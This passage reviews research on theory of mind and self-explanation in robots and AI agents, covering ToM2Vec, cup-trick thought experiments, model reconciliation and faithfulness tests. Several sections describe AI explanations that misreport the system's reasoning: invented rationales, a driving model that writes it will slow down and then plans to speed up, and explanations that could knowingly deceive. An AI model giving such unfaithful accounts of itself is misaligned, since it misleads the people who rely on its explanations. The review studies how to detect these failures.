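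During training, two copies of the model Qwen3-8B play together. One writes out its private reasoning, and the researchers take ten samples of the network's internal activity from different points in that text. Each sample is a long list of numbers, or vector. The other copy sees only the game from its own side and has to produce ten vectors of its own. Its training loss is

L = 1 − average of cos(ẑₖ, zₖ) over the ten vectors

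where ẑₖ is the predicted vector and zₖ is the partner's. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect match gives a loss of 0. After training, the agent no longer needs access to its partner's thoughts. It produces ten vectors before each decision, and they influence the reasoning and action that follow.

In Overcooked, the untrained model scored 94.7 on average, and the model trained with ToM2Vec scored 106.7. An agent that could see its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half the gain that full access gave. Training a model to describe its partner's reasoning in words raised the score only to 97.6. ToM2Vec also helped when the partner ran on GPT-5.4, which was not used in training.

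The researchers then asked the agent what its partner believed the agent was trying to do. This is second-order theory of mind in the broad sense, because the partner's belief is about the agent's intention. The trained model chose the right answer from six options 52.3% of the time, up from 41.7% before training. However, if the partner usually understands what the agent is doing, the agent can often answer correctly by reporting its own intention.

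ToM2Vec's false-belief test avoids that problem but is only first-order. One player puts ingredients in cupboards and leaves, and a second player moves them. The model watches all of this and has to say where the first player will look. Accuracy rose from 74% to 88% over 50 runs, but the untrained model also reached 88% when it reasoned three times and took the majority answer. In a second-order version, the partner would misread what the agent is trying to do, and the agent would have to say what its partner thinks it is trying to do.

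## How do first-order models fail when asked for second-order explanations?

A first-order belief-desire model lacks the information needed to answer the question "Did you know I was tricking you?" A robot that relies on one may answer anyway, by reporting something related or making up a reason. It may also have learned a habit that observers mistake for suspicion. These mistakes have different causes, so they need different tests.

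### What existing methods explain

Suppose a person distracts a robot, moves the ball from the blue cup to the red cup, and leaves the red cup slightly out of place. The robot then lifts the red cup, and the person asks why. The robot's answer depends on which explanation method its designers chose.

Feature-importance methods show which parts of the input affected the choice. One such method blurs small patches of the camera image in turn and measures how much the policy's output changes. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) describes how this technique revealed that an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* was not tracking the ghosts. In the cup game, the same method would probably highlight the red cup. It might also highlight the person's hand, but the highlight would look the same whether the robot treated the hand as an obstacle or as part of a trick.

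Reward decomposition splits an action's value by type of reward. If the robot earns reward for finding the ball and loses a little for taking time, the expected values of lifting the red cup might be 0.80 for finding the ball and −0.10 for time, compared with 0.20 and −0.05 for the blue cup. The explanation is then that the red cup is better by 0.60 for finding the ball and worse by 0.05 for time.

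Causal methods trace how an action leads to a goal. In an example from Wells and Bednarz, a user asked an agent playing the strategy game *StarCraft II* why it had not built barracks. The agent replied that supply depots were more desirable, given its goal of destroying units and buildings. The cup robot could similarly reply that lifting the red cup would uncover the ball.

A robot that plans with a POMDP can also state its beliefs and goals. In an online military exercise, one such robot could tell its human team, "I believe that there are no threats in the market square." The cup robot could say that it believed the ball was under the red cup and wanted to find it.

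None of these answers has to mention what the person believes or intends. Wells and Bednarz covered only 25 studies, 16 of which used video games, but the larger literature since then has a similar focus. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers. Of the works that explain single actions, 54 rank the features of the agent's situation and 31 describe what the agent expects to follow, such as a reward or a new state. Only 55 of the 238 works directly about explaining these agents included a user study, so researchers know little about what people read into such explanations. For example, someone who sees their own hand highlighted may well conclude that the robot guessed what they intended.

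The explanation methods could mention other people's beliefs if designers included those beliefs in the model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys agents that store beliefs, desires and intentions and use them to choose plans. It defines an agent's beliefs as its knowledge about the world, "including itself and other agents". A designer could likewise add a person's belief to a causal graph. The first-order limit comes from the model's variables, so a better explanation method won't remove it.

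### Two people, one explanation

Imagine that training has taught the robot to tell people where the ball is if they don't already know. Ann and Ben leave the room, and an assistant moves the ball from the blue cup to the red one. Before they come back, the robot hears a friend tell Ben about the move. When they return, the robot tells Ann that the ball is under the red cup and says nothing to Ben.

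Ann asks why the robot told her where the ball was. According to a first-order model, the robot believed the ball was under the red cup and wanted people to find it. But the robot had the same belief and goal when it stayed silent with Ben, who had already heard about the move. The model therefore has to predict the same action in both cases, and can't explain why the robot spoke to Ann but not to Ben. If 40% of people have already heard about the move, and the robot tells everyone except them, the model can predict its behaviour at most 60% of the time.

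To test for this failure, an experimenter can change what the person has learned while keeping every variable in the model the same. Ann and Ben are a suitable pair even if the model records who was in the room, because both were outside. The robot must have a chance to notice the difference, as it did when it overheard the friend. If its action then changes but its explanation doesn't, the explanation has left out something that affected the action. If neither changes, the policy probably doesn't depend on what the person knows, and the same explanation is correct for both people.

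### Answers to a different question

Ann then asks the robot, "Where did you think I thought the ball was?" A robot that tracked her belief would answer "under the blue cup", because she didn't see the ball being moved to the red cup. A robot with only a first-order model can report only its own belief about the ball, so it answers "under the red cup", which is where the ball was, not where Ann thought it was.

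A yes-or-no question can do more harm. Wells and Bednarz describe a system by Hayes and Shah that matches a user's question to a template such as "When do you do {action}?" It then finds the relevant situations, works out what they have in common and composes a sentence. A question about someone's intentions would need its own template. If a system without one treated "Did you know I was tricking you?" as "Did you know the ball had moved?", it would answer "Yes", and the person would take this to mean that the robot had recognized the trick.

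With two cups, the answer "red" could reflect either where the ball is or where the robot believes it is. A third location separates the two, as in the chocolate story. If the assistant moves the ball again, to a green cup, while the robot is looking away, "green" matches the ball's actual location, "red" matches the robot's own belief, and "blue" matches what the robot should think Ann believes.

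*Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind* (2024) proposes a related test on a grid. A black agent must stand between a green agent and the green agent's target. The target sometimes moves, and the experimenters vary what each agent can see. An observing network must predict where the black agent thinks the green agent believes the target is. The paper reports no results. It also says researchers have missed the opportunity to model higher orders of theory of mind, which overlooks Hiatt and Trafton's second-order simulations from 2015.

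For yes-or-no questions, the right answer should be "yes" in half the trials, so that a robot can't score well by always saying yes. The scoring should also accept "I don't keep track of that", which is the correct answer for a robot without the relevant variable.

### Invented reasons

Suppose the robot's policy is to lift whichever cup has shifted since the previous image. A separate language model is given the video and generates an explanation in the robot's voice: "I realised you had distracted me so that you could move the ball." The explanation fits the action, but the policy only detected which cup had shifted and computed nothing about distraction or the person's intentions.

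Systems that learn their explanations from people are especially likely to do this. Ehsan and colleagues, whose work Wells and Bednarz review, had people play *Frogger* and give a reason aloud for each move. They then trained a network to produce similar sentences about an agent's moves, which they called rationales because they need not explain how the agent works. In user studies, the rationales did about as well as explanations that people had prepared. If players of the cup game said "he's trying to trick me", a network trained on their remarks could attribute the same suspicion to a robot that didn't have it.

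A model that writes out its reasoning before it acts may not follow that reasoning either. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied driving models of this kind in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* and distinguished functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chooses its action. When they added a cyclist to one scene, a model wrote that it needed to slow down and then planned to speed up.

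Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check whether a model's reasoning agreed with the scene, with itself and with the planned path. They used the critic's judgements as part of the reward for a driving model. On German driving data the model had not trained on, the share of fully consistent responses rose from 27.7% to 61.4%. Rewarding only an accurate path raised it to 43.4%.

The researchers acknowledge that a model can produce consistent reasoning and still choose its action in some other way. The cup robot's story about being distracted is consistent with lifting the red cup.

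A stronger test is to change either the model's written decision or the scene, then see whether its driving changes to match. If an experimenter replaces a driving model's written decision to keep its lane with a decision to turn right, a faithful model should turn right. If a model says it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, it should drive straight on once the tree is removed. Foutter and colleagues changed the scene, adding hazards to 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both its reasoning and its driving in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for an established driving model. The difference is about five scenes versus three, which is too small to show that the training helped.

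The same tests work for the cup example. If the robot reasons in words before acting, the experimenter can replace "You are trying to trick me" with "You are tidying up" and see whether the robot still lifts the red cup. If a language model writes the explanation afterwards, changing the words cannot affect the action, so the experimenter can instead show the model videos of robots that follow a known simple rule. If the model attributes suspicion to those robots too, it is basing its explanation on the video and not on the policy.

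Language models' explanations of their own answers raise a similar problem. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), one reason to doubt them is that the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, without access to information about how the answer was produced. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit such explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose the robot looks away, then turns back to see a cat walking off after bumping the red cup. An observer told that the robot suspects tricks will expect it to lift the blue cup, where it last saw the ball. The robot lifts the red cup because that cup has moved, so the invented explanation has made the observer's prediction worse.

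Designers can reduce made-up claims by limiting the information they give the language model. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour and gave a language model the branch that led to the chosen action. For the cup robot, the branch might read "the red cup has shifted, so lift it". This produced significantly fewer false claims than giving the language model examples of the agent's behaviour. This matters because the lay participants in their study had trouble spotting false claims.

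### Habits mistaken for suspicion

Sometimes the explanation has a basis in the policy but describes it wrongly. Suppose that during training, people always waved towards the door before moving the ball, and the robot learned to switch cups after a wave. Its behaviour now depends on a signal that accompanied an intention to trick it during training. But if it responds only to the wave, the explanation "it thinks I'm trying to trick it" is still false.

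It may still be fair to say that the robot switches cups to find the ball. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes that model-free agents react to states "with no introspection". But it argues that neither psychology nor law rules out attributing intent to such an agent, as long as people consider its whole policy and the environment in which it learned that policy. This justifies attributing a goal to the robot, but more evidence is needed to attribute a belief about somebody else's intention.

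Methods that infer mental states from behaviour have the same limit. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) attributes desires and intentions to an agent by observing it. The method can then answer questions such as "What do you intend to do now?" These answers are about what the agent is trying to do, and a robot can pursue a goal without any view of what the person wants. The answers also depend partly on the user, who sets a "commitment threshold" that trades the reliability of the explanations against their interpretability.

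To find out whether the robot has a habit or a belief, the experimenter has to test it in cases where the wave and the intention don't occur together. The robot then needs other evidence of the intention, such as overhearing the person's plan.

| Situation | Robot that switches after a wave | Robot that considers the person's intention |
|---|---|---|
| The person waves to a friend and has no plan to trick the robot | Lifts the other cup | Lifts the cup where it last saw the ball |
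| The person tells a friend about the trick, then distracts the robot by dropping a spoon | Lifts the cup where it last saw the ball | Lifts the other cup |

The robot needs to have had no training with the overheard plan or the spoon, because otherwise it could have learned another habit for each. In the situation with the friend, it also needs to see whom the person is waving at.

### One action, several explanations

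A first-order model can fit second-order behaviour perfectly with the wrong goal. Suppose the robot sees the ball go under the red cup but lifts the blue one because it wants the person to think that the trick worked. A model that includes only the robot's goal and its belief about the ball can explain this choice if the robot's goal is set to avoiding the ball.

Even two simple strategies can be impossible to tell apart from one action. In a simulated rescue mission used by Zhang and colleagues, a robot moving east might be on its way to clear rubble or to explore new rooms. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 explain 20 ambiguous moves by robots whose strategy was to explore. When given only examples of the robots' behaviour, GPT-4 never identified the strategy. When given the decision-tree branch, it identified the strategy 90% of the time but the specific goal only 35% of the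 time. The tree helps because the researchers fitted it to many situations, including some where the strategies lead to different actions.

More observations do not help if all the candidate explanations predict the same behaviour. The experimenter should write down the candidates and look for situations in which their predictions differ. In the opening example, the robot looked away while the person moved the ball, and then lifted the red cup. The table lists four explanations and what each predicts in three new trials, all starting with the ball under the blue cup.

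| Explanation | Order of belief | The person distracts the robot and nudges the red cup, but leaves the ball | A door slams and nobody touches the cups | The person distracts the robot, moves the ball to the red cup and puts both cups back exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second camera shows it where the ball is, and it wants the ball | First | Blue | Blue | Red |
| It thinks the ball is still under the blue cup and wants to leave it there | First | Red | Red | Red |
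| It suspects a trick and wants the ball | Second | Red | Blue | Red |
| It lifts a cup that has shifted, or otherwise the one where it last saw the ball | None needed | Red | Blue | Blue |

Together, the three trials distinguish between these explanations, but they can't rule out others that nobody has listed. A robot that habitually switches cups whenever a person distracts it would behave exactly like one that suspects a trick. The experimenter would need something like the wave test to tell the two apart.

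### Reporting and correcting

Thellman and de Graaf treat answering a person's question and correcting someone who has not asked as one problem, but the two tasks have very different requirements. If a person asks whether the robot knew about the trick, a first-order robot can truthfully say, "I don't track what you intend. I lifted the red cup because it had moved." The first sentence is the same for everyone, so the manufacturer could write it in advance, and the robot needs no theory of mind to say it.

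The designers do have to know that it is true, which they can check easily in a hand-written first-order model. But a trained network may have learned information about people's goals without anyone intending it to, as some game-playing agents have. Designers would need to run tests like those with Ben's friend and the wave before promising that a robot with such a network ignores people's intentions.

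Correcting people who have not asked is much harder, because the robot first has to detect the misunderstanding. The table counts an intention as a first-order state, which Thellman and de Graaf's broad use of the term allows.

| Who holds the mental state | Its content | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Person | I intend to trick the robot | First |
| Robot | The person intends to trick me | Second |
| Person | The robot thinks I intend to trick it | Third |
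| Robot | The person thinks I think they intend to trick me | Fourth |

Detecting the misunderstanding therefore takes third-order theory of mind. (If intending to trick the robot means intending to give it a false belief, every order goes up by one.)

A robot that can do this has far more theory of mind than the person mistakenly attributed to it. It could no longer truthfully say that it does not track people's intentions, only that it can consider them but did not suspect a trick this time. The person would find that claim harder to believe or check.

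The robot would also need evidence of what the person thinks. Someone who says "You saw right through me!" provides it directly, and a robot could respond to that phrase with a simple rule. Other behaviour, such as refusing an unfair offer in the distraction experiment, is weaker evidence. Suppose that 60% of people who think the robot suspected them refuse such an offer, and 40% of others do. If the robot starts from the experiment's figure of 19%, one refusal raises the probability that a person holds this belief to only 26%, and three in a row to 44%. Most people it corrected after a refusal would not have had the misunderstanding, and hearing "I didn't think you were trying to trick me" might give them the idea.

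Existing systems that correct people solve an easier problem. Wells and Bednarz describe RARE, which watches someone play a Sudoku-style game, infers which rules they are following and points out what they have missed. Players found it more helpful than a system that only warned them of mistakes, though RARE's developers said it does not scale. RARE models what a person believes about the game, which is first-order theory of mind, while the robot would need third-order theory of mind.

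### Could the robot just tell everyone?

A standing disclosure, such as "I watch the ball. I don't track what you intend", reaches everyone who has the misunderstanding, so the robot doesn't have to identify them. Its wording matters. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) warns that explanations of a robot's decisions may be of little use to a non-expert whose understanding of the task differs from the robot's. A plain sentence might therefore work, but a notice about belief states and policies probably wouldn't.

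People may also ignore a notice or fail to apply it, as some of Thellman and Ziemke's participants did after being told about Pepper's senses. Wells and Bednarz report that people working with a robot that was always right did not question its decisions and may have ignored some of its explanations. A robot that keeps finding the ball could have the same effect, and its success might also convince people that it recognizes tricks.

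The robot could repeat the message when it matters. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) proposes a simple way to choose the moment. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user expects next. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list. In a survey of 33 people about a kitchen robot, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that someone wanted an explanation. Respondents rated the usefulness of explanations that gave the key circumstances behind an action at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 1.59 for explanations that gave only the robot's goal.

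But surprise is a poor sign of this misunderstanding. People who think the robot has seen through the trick expect it to lift the red cup, so they are not surprised when it does. They would be surprised if it lifted the blue one, and an explanation would help then. To cover both cases, designers could have the robot explain its choice after every distraction by saying, "I lifted the red cup because it had moved." This explanation relies on an event the robot can see and gives the kind of circumstance that Wang and colleagues' participants found useful.

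A robot can also choose an explanation that suits several possible listeners. Saulières describes a planning method that looks for the fewest corrections to a person's understanding that would make the robot's plan look best to that person too. The method works even when the robot is unsure what the person thinks. In the cups example, the robot could add "I don't track what you intend" to its explanation. This would correct listeners who think the robot suspected them and do little harm to the rest.

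For a robot that really is first-order, repeating a disclosure after distractions looks more practical than detecting misunderstandings. An experiment could test this without a robot that has third-order theory of mind, because researchers could identify the misunderstanding themselves by asking every participant beforehand what they think the robot knows. One group would get no correction, another would get the repeated disclosure, and in a third, researchers would correct only the people who had the misunderstanding. If about 19% of participants have it, each group would need about 263 people to include 50 of them, or roughly 790 people in all, compared with 155 in the original experiment. The researchers would then compare how people with the misunderstanding in each group treat the robot's unfair offers. If the disclosure changed their behaviour as much as the targeted correction did,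 even perfect detection would add nothing for this misunderstanding.

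## Does an agent that models people's beliefs about it explain itself better?

In an experiment by Callaghan and colleagues, people taught a virtual learner more effectively when it modelled what they thought it knew. It is less clear whether they understood the learner any better. Other researchers have built robots that correct people's beliefs about the world or about the robot itself, but none of the systems below corrects a person who wrongly thinks a robot has detected a trick.

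### A learner that tracks its teacher's view of it

In the experiment, people taught the learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values for each. A rule assigns a different value of one feature to each bin. For example, red cards might go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, while green cards could go in either. There are 24 possible rules (4 × 3 × 2). On each turn the teacher places a card, and the learner replies with a statement about the rule. The teacher ends the session when they are certain that the learner knows the rule, but it continues if they are wrong.

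The learner gives each possible rule a probability. It also keeps several models of the teacher, each with an estimate of what the teacher thinks the learner believes. It uses the I-POMDP framework to update these beliefs but not to plan ahead, and it chooses what to say using a simpler scoring rule.

The learner's models of the teacher differ in how strongly two biases affect the teacher. The representativeness heuristic means judging how likely something is by how much it resembles what one has in mind. A teacher who relies on it keeps placing red and blue cards because they look like the rule, and forgets the cards that would eliminate other features. Confirmation bias means looking for and expecting evidence that fits what one already believes. A teacher with this bias expects the learner to talk about red and blue, and may miss what a remark about diamonds reveals. Whenever the teacher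 places a card, the learner raises the probability of the models that predicted it.

By default, the learner states something it is uncertain about, such as "I'm unsure if the Class is Color." If it detects a large enough gap between its own belief and the belief that the teacher seems to attribute to it, it adds a correction. One correction begins "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and goes on to say that the class could still be fill. With a single model of the teacher, the score that triggers a correction is

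score = p × q × |p − q|

where *p* is the probability that the learner gives to a feature, and *q* is the probability that the teacher thinks the learner gives to it. Suppose the learner gives "shape" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher seems to think that it is 0.95. The score is then about 0.21. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the gap is wider but the score is only 0.07, because the formula multiplies the gap by the learner's own belief. The learner might therefore say nothing about some of the largest misunderstandings.

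### Better teaching, but perhaps not better understanding

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after excluding three who had misunderstood the task and two whose software had failed. Each participant taught three learners. One was the second-order learner. The others were zero-order, with beliefs about the rule but none about the teacher. (The researchers left out a first-order learner, which would have behaved like a zero-order one.)

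The zero-order learners could not produce corrections, so the researchers let them sometimes make two statements of uncertainty in one turn. One learner did this at random times, and the other did it whenever the second-order model would have given a correction.

The main measure was how informative each card was, as a share of the most informative card the teacher could have placed. After turns with a single statement, which had the same form for all three learners, informativeness differed significantly between conditions (F(2,58) = 7.163, p < 0.002). Both learners that used the second-order model's timing got more informative cards than the learner that used random timing. After turns with two statements, the second-order learner did better than both zero-order learners (F(2,58) = 7.888, p < 0.0009). Both the timing and the content of the corrections therefore seem to have helped.

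But the content may have helped simply because the correction names both the rule the teacher seems to have in mind and a rule the learner has not yet excluded. A zero-order learner could often do nearly the same by saying, "I think it's shape, but it could still be fill." The researchers did not test a learner designed to pair its statements this way.

Two other measures more directly reflect how well the teachers understood the learner. A teacher who overestimates the learner will try to end the session too early, and one who underestimates it will keep placing cards after it has learned the rule. Teachers earned up to a dollar extra for stopping at the right moment, so they had a reason to avoid both mistakes. With the second-order learner, early attempts to stop fell, but the drop was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). There was no significant change in the number of unnecessary cards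 or in the time teachers took to choose a card or complete a session.

Participants rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, giving it an average of 3.62, against 3.14 for each of the other two. But they were not significantly more confident that they had understood what it knew, and they did not find it significantly more pleasant to teach. Many wrote that the three learners were equally easy to teach or that they could not tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people taught the second-order learner better without necessarily noticing. With 30 participants and an easy task, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in understanding.

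### When people reject the correction

A correction helps only if the person believes it. *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a 98-person experiment in which correcting people's false beliefs did not make a robot seem more trustworthy, warm or competent. Participants saw three coloured balls go into three boxes. While they were away filling in a questionnaire, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. When they came back and asked the Pepper robot for a ball, it pointed to a box. If they disagreed because of their outdated belief, one version of the robot told them they were mistaken.

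Only eight of the 50 people who met this version accepted the correction. Some of the others were "surprised and suspicious", and some trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several said that a detailed account of what had happened would have been more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the robot could say it saw the experimenter swap the balls.

Comparing the two versions therefore mostly means comparing people who rejected a correction with people who never received one. The eight who accepted it rated the robot's moral trustworthiness about 1.75 points higher than the 42 who rejected it. Even if accepting the correction caused this whole difference, it would have raised the average for all 50 by only 0.28 points (1.75 × 8 ÷ 50). Accepting it may have caused none of the difference, since people who already trust robots are more likely to believe them.

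Angelopoulos and colleagues got more positive results from an online experiment with 110 participants. A simulated robot tidied away a ball and a teddy bear that had secretly changed places. One version considered where the participant thought the toys were and which toy they wanted it to fetch first. The others considered only the participant's beliefs, only their wishes, or neither. Participants found the two versions that considered beliefs more transparent, meaning easier to understand and predict, than the other two.

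However, the versions that considered beliefs also told participants that someone had moved the toys, while the others only said that they were picking something up. That announcement alone might explain the result, and a robot could make it without modelling anyone's beliefs if it remembered where the toys used to be.

The effect on trust was less consistent. Participants trusted the version that considered only beliefs more than the one that considered neither beliefs nor wishes. The version that considered both had the highest transparency, but participants did not trust it significantly more than any other.

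Testing whether people predict the robot's behaviour more accurately after an explanation may be more useful than measuring their trust. A person who learns that the robot did not see through their trick should expect less of it next time, so an explanation that corrects their view of the robot could lower their trust in it.

Robots also need to judge whether a false belief is worth correcting. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks objects are, and a language model picks out the mistakes that matter for what the person is doing. In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) test this judgement in simulated homes. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should wait until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then bring it to him from the refrigerator.

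### Inferring what people think of the robot

A robot has to find out what a person believes about it before it can correct that belief. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) tried to infer this from how people move. Participants steered a character across a grid, past an agent that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. The researchers told them beforehand which strategy the agent would use and checked that they understood.

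The method calculates how good each move would be for a person who expects the agent to follow a particular strategy, and treats better moves as more likely. For example, a person who expects the agent to stand still might step right next to it with a probability of 40%, and a person who expects a chase might do so with a probability of 10%. If the two expectations start out equally likely, one such step raises the probability that the person expects the agent to stand still to 80%.

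In tests on 92 participants, the method identified the strategy people expected of the agent 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It mostly confused strategies that call for similar caution, such as standing still and heading for a known goal, because people can safely walk close to an agent doing either. Modelling these expectations did not clearly improve predictions of where people were going.

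Brooks and Szafir suggest that a robot could use such inferences to find and correct errors in how people see it. The robot would need much better accuracy or stronger evidence before speaking. The researchers had made sure that all the participants viewed the agent correctly, yet the method's best guess about that view was wrong 54.8% of the time. In more than half of the trials, a robot that acted on each guess would have tried to correct a misunderstanding that did not exist.

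### Changing the person's model just enough

The planning method that Saulières describes is a form of model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the person's model of the robot. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so to move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about these requirements will think tucking the arm is a wasted step.

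The robot compares its own model with the person's. Each model includes the goal, the starting situation, and what every action requires, does and costs. The robot then looks for the smallest set of changes *E* for which

cost of π in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

where π is the robot's plan and M is the person's model. For Fetch, one change is enough, which is that driving requires a tucked arm. The person can then see that no cheaper plan would work, and the robot need not mention its torso. Every change must also agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot without this restriction could deceive people with explanations that it knows are false.

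Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time. In four test problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they differed in ten. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with continuous change, so no program can always find the best plan for them.

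In a second paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people. Twenty-seven participants supervised a simulated rescue robot whose map differed from theirs, and judged whether its routes were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, and most participants said their trust in the robot had grown. But everyone could ask for explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations or familiarity increased trust.

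The method could in principle correct beliefs about the robot's mind, because *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats the person's model as their estimate of the robot's model. But it would miss the misunderstanding that worries Thellman and de Graaf. In the cup game, someone who thinks the robot has seen through the trick already expects it to lift the red cup, so the method, which looks for the smallest explanation, would give none.

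A designer could instead require the person's model to also predict what the robot would do in other situations. For example, if the robot only notices shifted cups and a trick leaves both in place, the person would wrongly expect the robot to succeed. The models would then make different predictions, and the robot would have something to correct.

### Letting the person's question reveal the mistake

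*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that doesn't require modeling the user in advance. When a user asks why the arm can't grasp a greenish cup, a language model checks the question against the objects the robot knows, the objects it currently detects and the actions available to it. The system then tells the user what is missing.

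The user may wrongly think that the robot knows a kind of object, sees a particular object, has a certain skill, or can use that skill right now. Their question shows what they assume.

The same approach would work for the question "Did you know I was tricking you?" A robot could search its own models for a variable about people's intentions, find none and say so. The system doesn't do this, because it is designed for questions about why the user or the robot cannot do something. It also gives explanations only when people ask for them.

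Users can also correct the robot. If it refuses to put something in the microwave because it has recorded the door as closed, the user can say that the door is open, and the system updates its record. This helps when the robot's sensors are wrong, but a mistaken or deceptive user could give the robot a false belief.

### Hand-built models and learned policies

Most of these robots rely on designers to list in advance what a person might believe. This takes work, and the robots can consider only the beliefs on the list. Callaghan and colleagues considered only 24 rules and two biases, and say they must address the amount of computation required before the method can handle more complex tasks. A trained network can learn things that nobody listed, as Mon-Williams and colleagues' Overcooked agent did with its partner's speed. But it learns them only where they affect its reward, and it has no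 built-in way to put them into words.

Designers can combine the two approaches. Angelopoulos and colleagues made the participant's belief part of the state in the robot's decision problem, then trained the robot by reinforcement learning over 10,000 simulated episodes, half of which had the toys change places. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a policy that takes people's false beliefs into account, as long as designers supply the variable for those beliefs.

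The *MindHelper* results also suggest that explicit beliefs help. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, intervened correctly less than 12.05% of the time when they chose actions directly. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 36.63% by adding a table of what each person believes and a component that decides when to update the table, reason, act or stay silent. The component may account for much of the gain, so the comparison doesn't show how much the table helped. The improved system still failed most of the time.

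An agent can also learn what to tell people. When nobody has written down what the user knows, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, use a simple learned model to decide which information would help. This saves the designers work, but a model can predict which explanation will help without representing what the user believes.

A hand-built model of a person can also assign high probability to a wrong conclusion. For example, a card-sorting learner might consider only two kinds of teacher: unbiased teachers, who place another red card with probability 0.1, and biased ones, who do so with probability 0.6. A teacher who places three more red cards to check that the learner is paying attention fits neither description. But if the learner starts from even odds, it will assign a 99.5% probability to the teacher being biased.

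In a simulation, Callaghan and colleagues' learner made a similar mistake. It told an unbiased teacher that the teacher seemed to want it to know that squiggles belonged in bin 1. The rule assigned diamonds to bin 1 and ovals to bin 2, and allowed squiggles in either. A human teacher could easily spot this error because the learner states what it thinks the teacher wants. People are much less likely to notice a similar error when a policy acts on it without stating it.

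Model reconciliation has a related weakness. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) notes that the approach usually assumes that the robot's model is correct, that the robot has access to the person's model, and that neither model involves uncertainty. Suppose a person already knows that Fetch must lower its torso before driving, but Fetch doesn't realise this. Fetch explains only that its arm must be tucked in. The person doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so they now expect a separate step for the torso and think the plan will fail.

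Chakraborti and colleagues also describe explanations that stay valid whatever else the person knows or learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, such an explanation takes two facts instead of one. These explanations took longer to compute in two of the three kinds of problem tested.

### Which misunderstandings the systems cover

The table gives the order of theory of mind each system needs, counting goals and intentions as mental states. For model reconciliation and the wheelchair robot, the order depends on what the person is mistaken about.

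| Study | What the system models | Order of theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Hellou and colleagues | Where the person thinks the balls are | First |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Where the person thinks the toys are, and which one they want first | First |
| Zhang and colleagues in *MindHelper* | Where the person thinks objects are, and what they are trying to do | First |
| Brooks and Szafir | How the person expects the agent to move | First, or second if its strategy counts as an intention |
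| Chakraborti and colleagues | What the person thinks the robot's goals, actions and situation are | First for actions and the situation, second for goals |
| Besch and colleagues | What the person thinks the robot knows, sees and can do | First for skills, second for what it knows and sees |
| Callaghan and colleagues | What the teacher thinks the learner knows about the rule | Second |

Even the second-order systems model only what people think the robot wants, or what they think it knows about cards and objects. None models a person's belief that the robot has worked out what they intend, which would take third-order theory of mind. A robot that could do this might offer a correction much like the card-sorting learner's, such as "It seems like you think I saw through your trick, but I only saw that the cup had moved."
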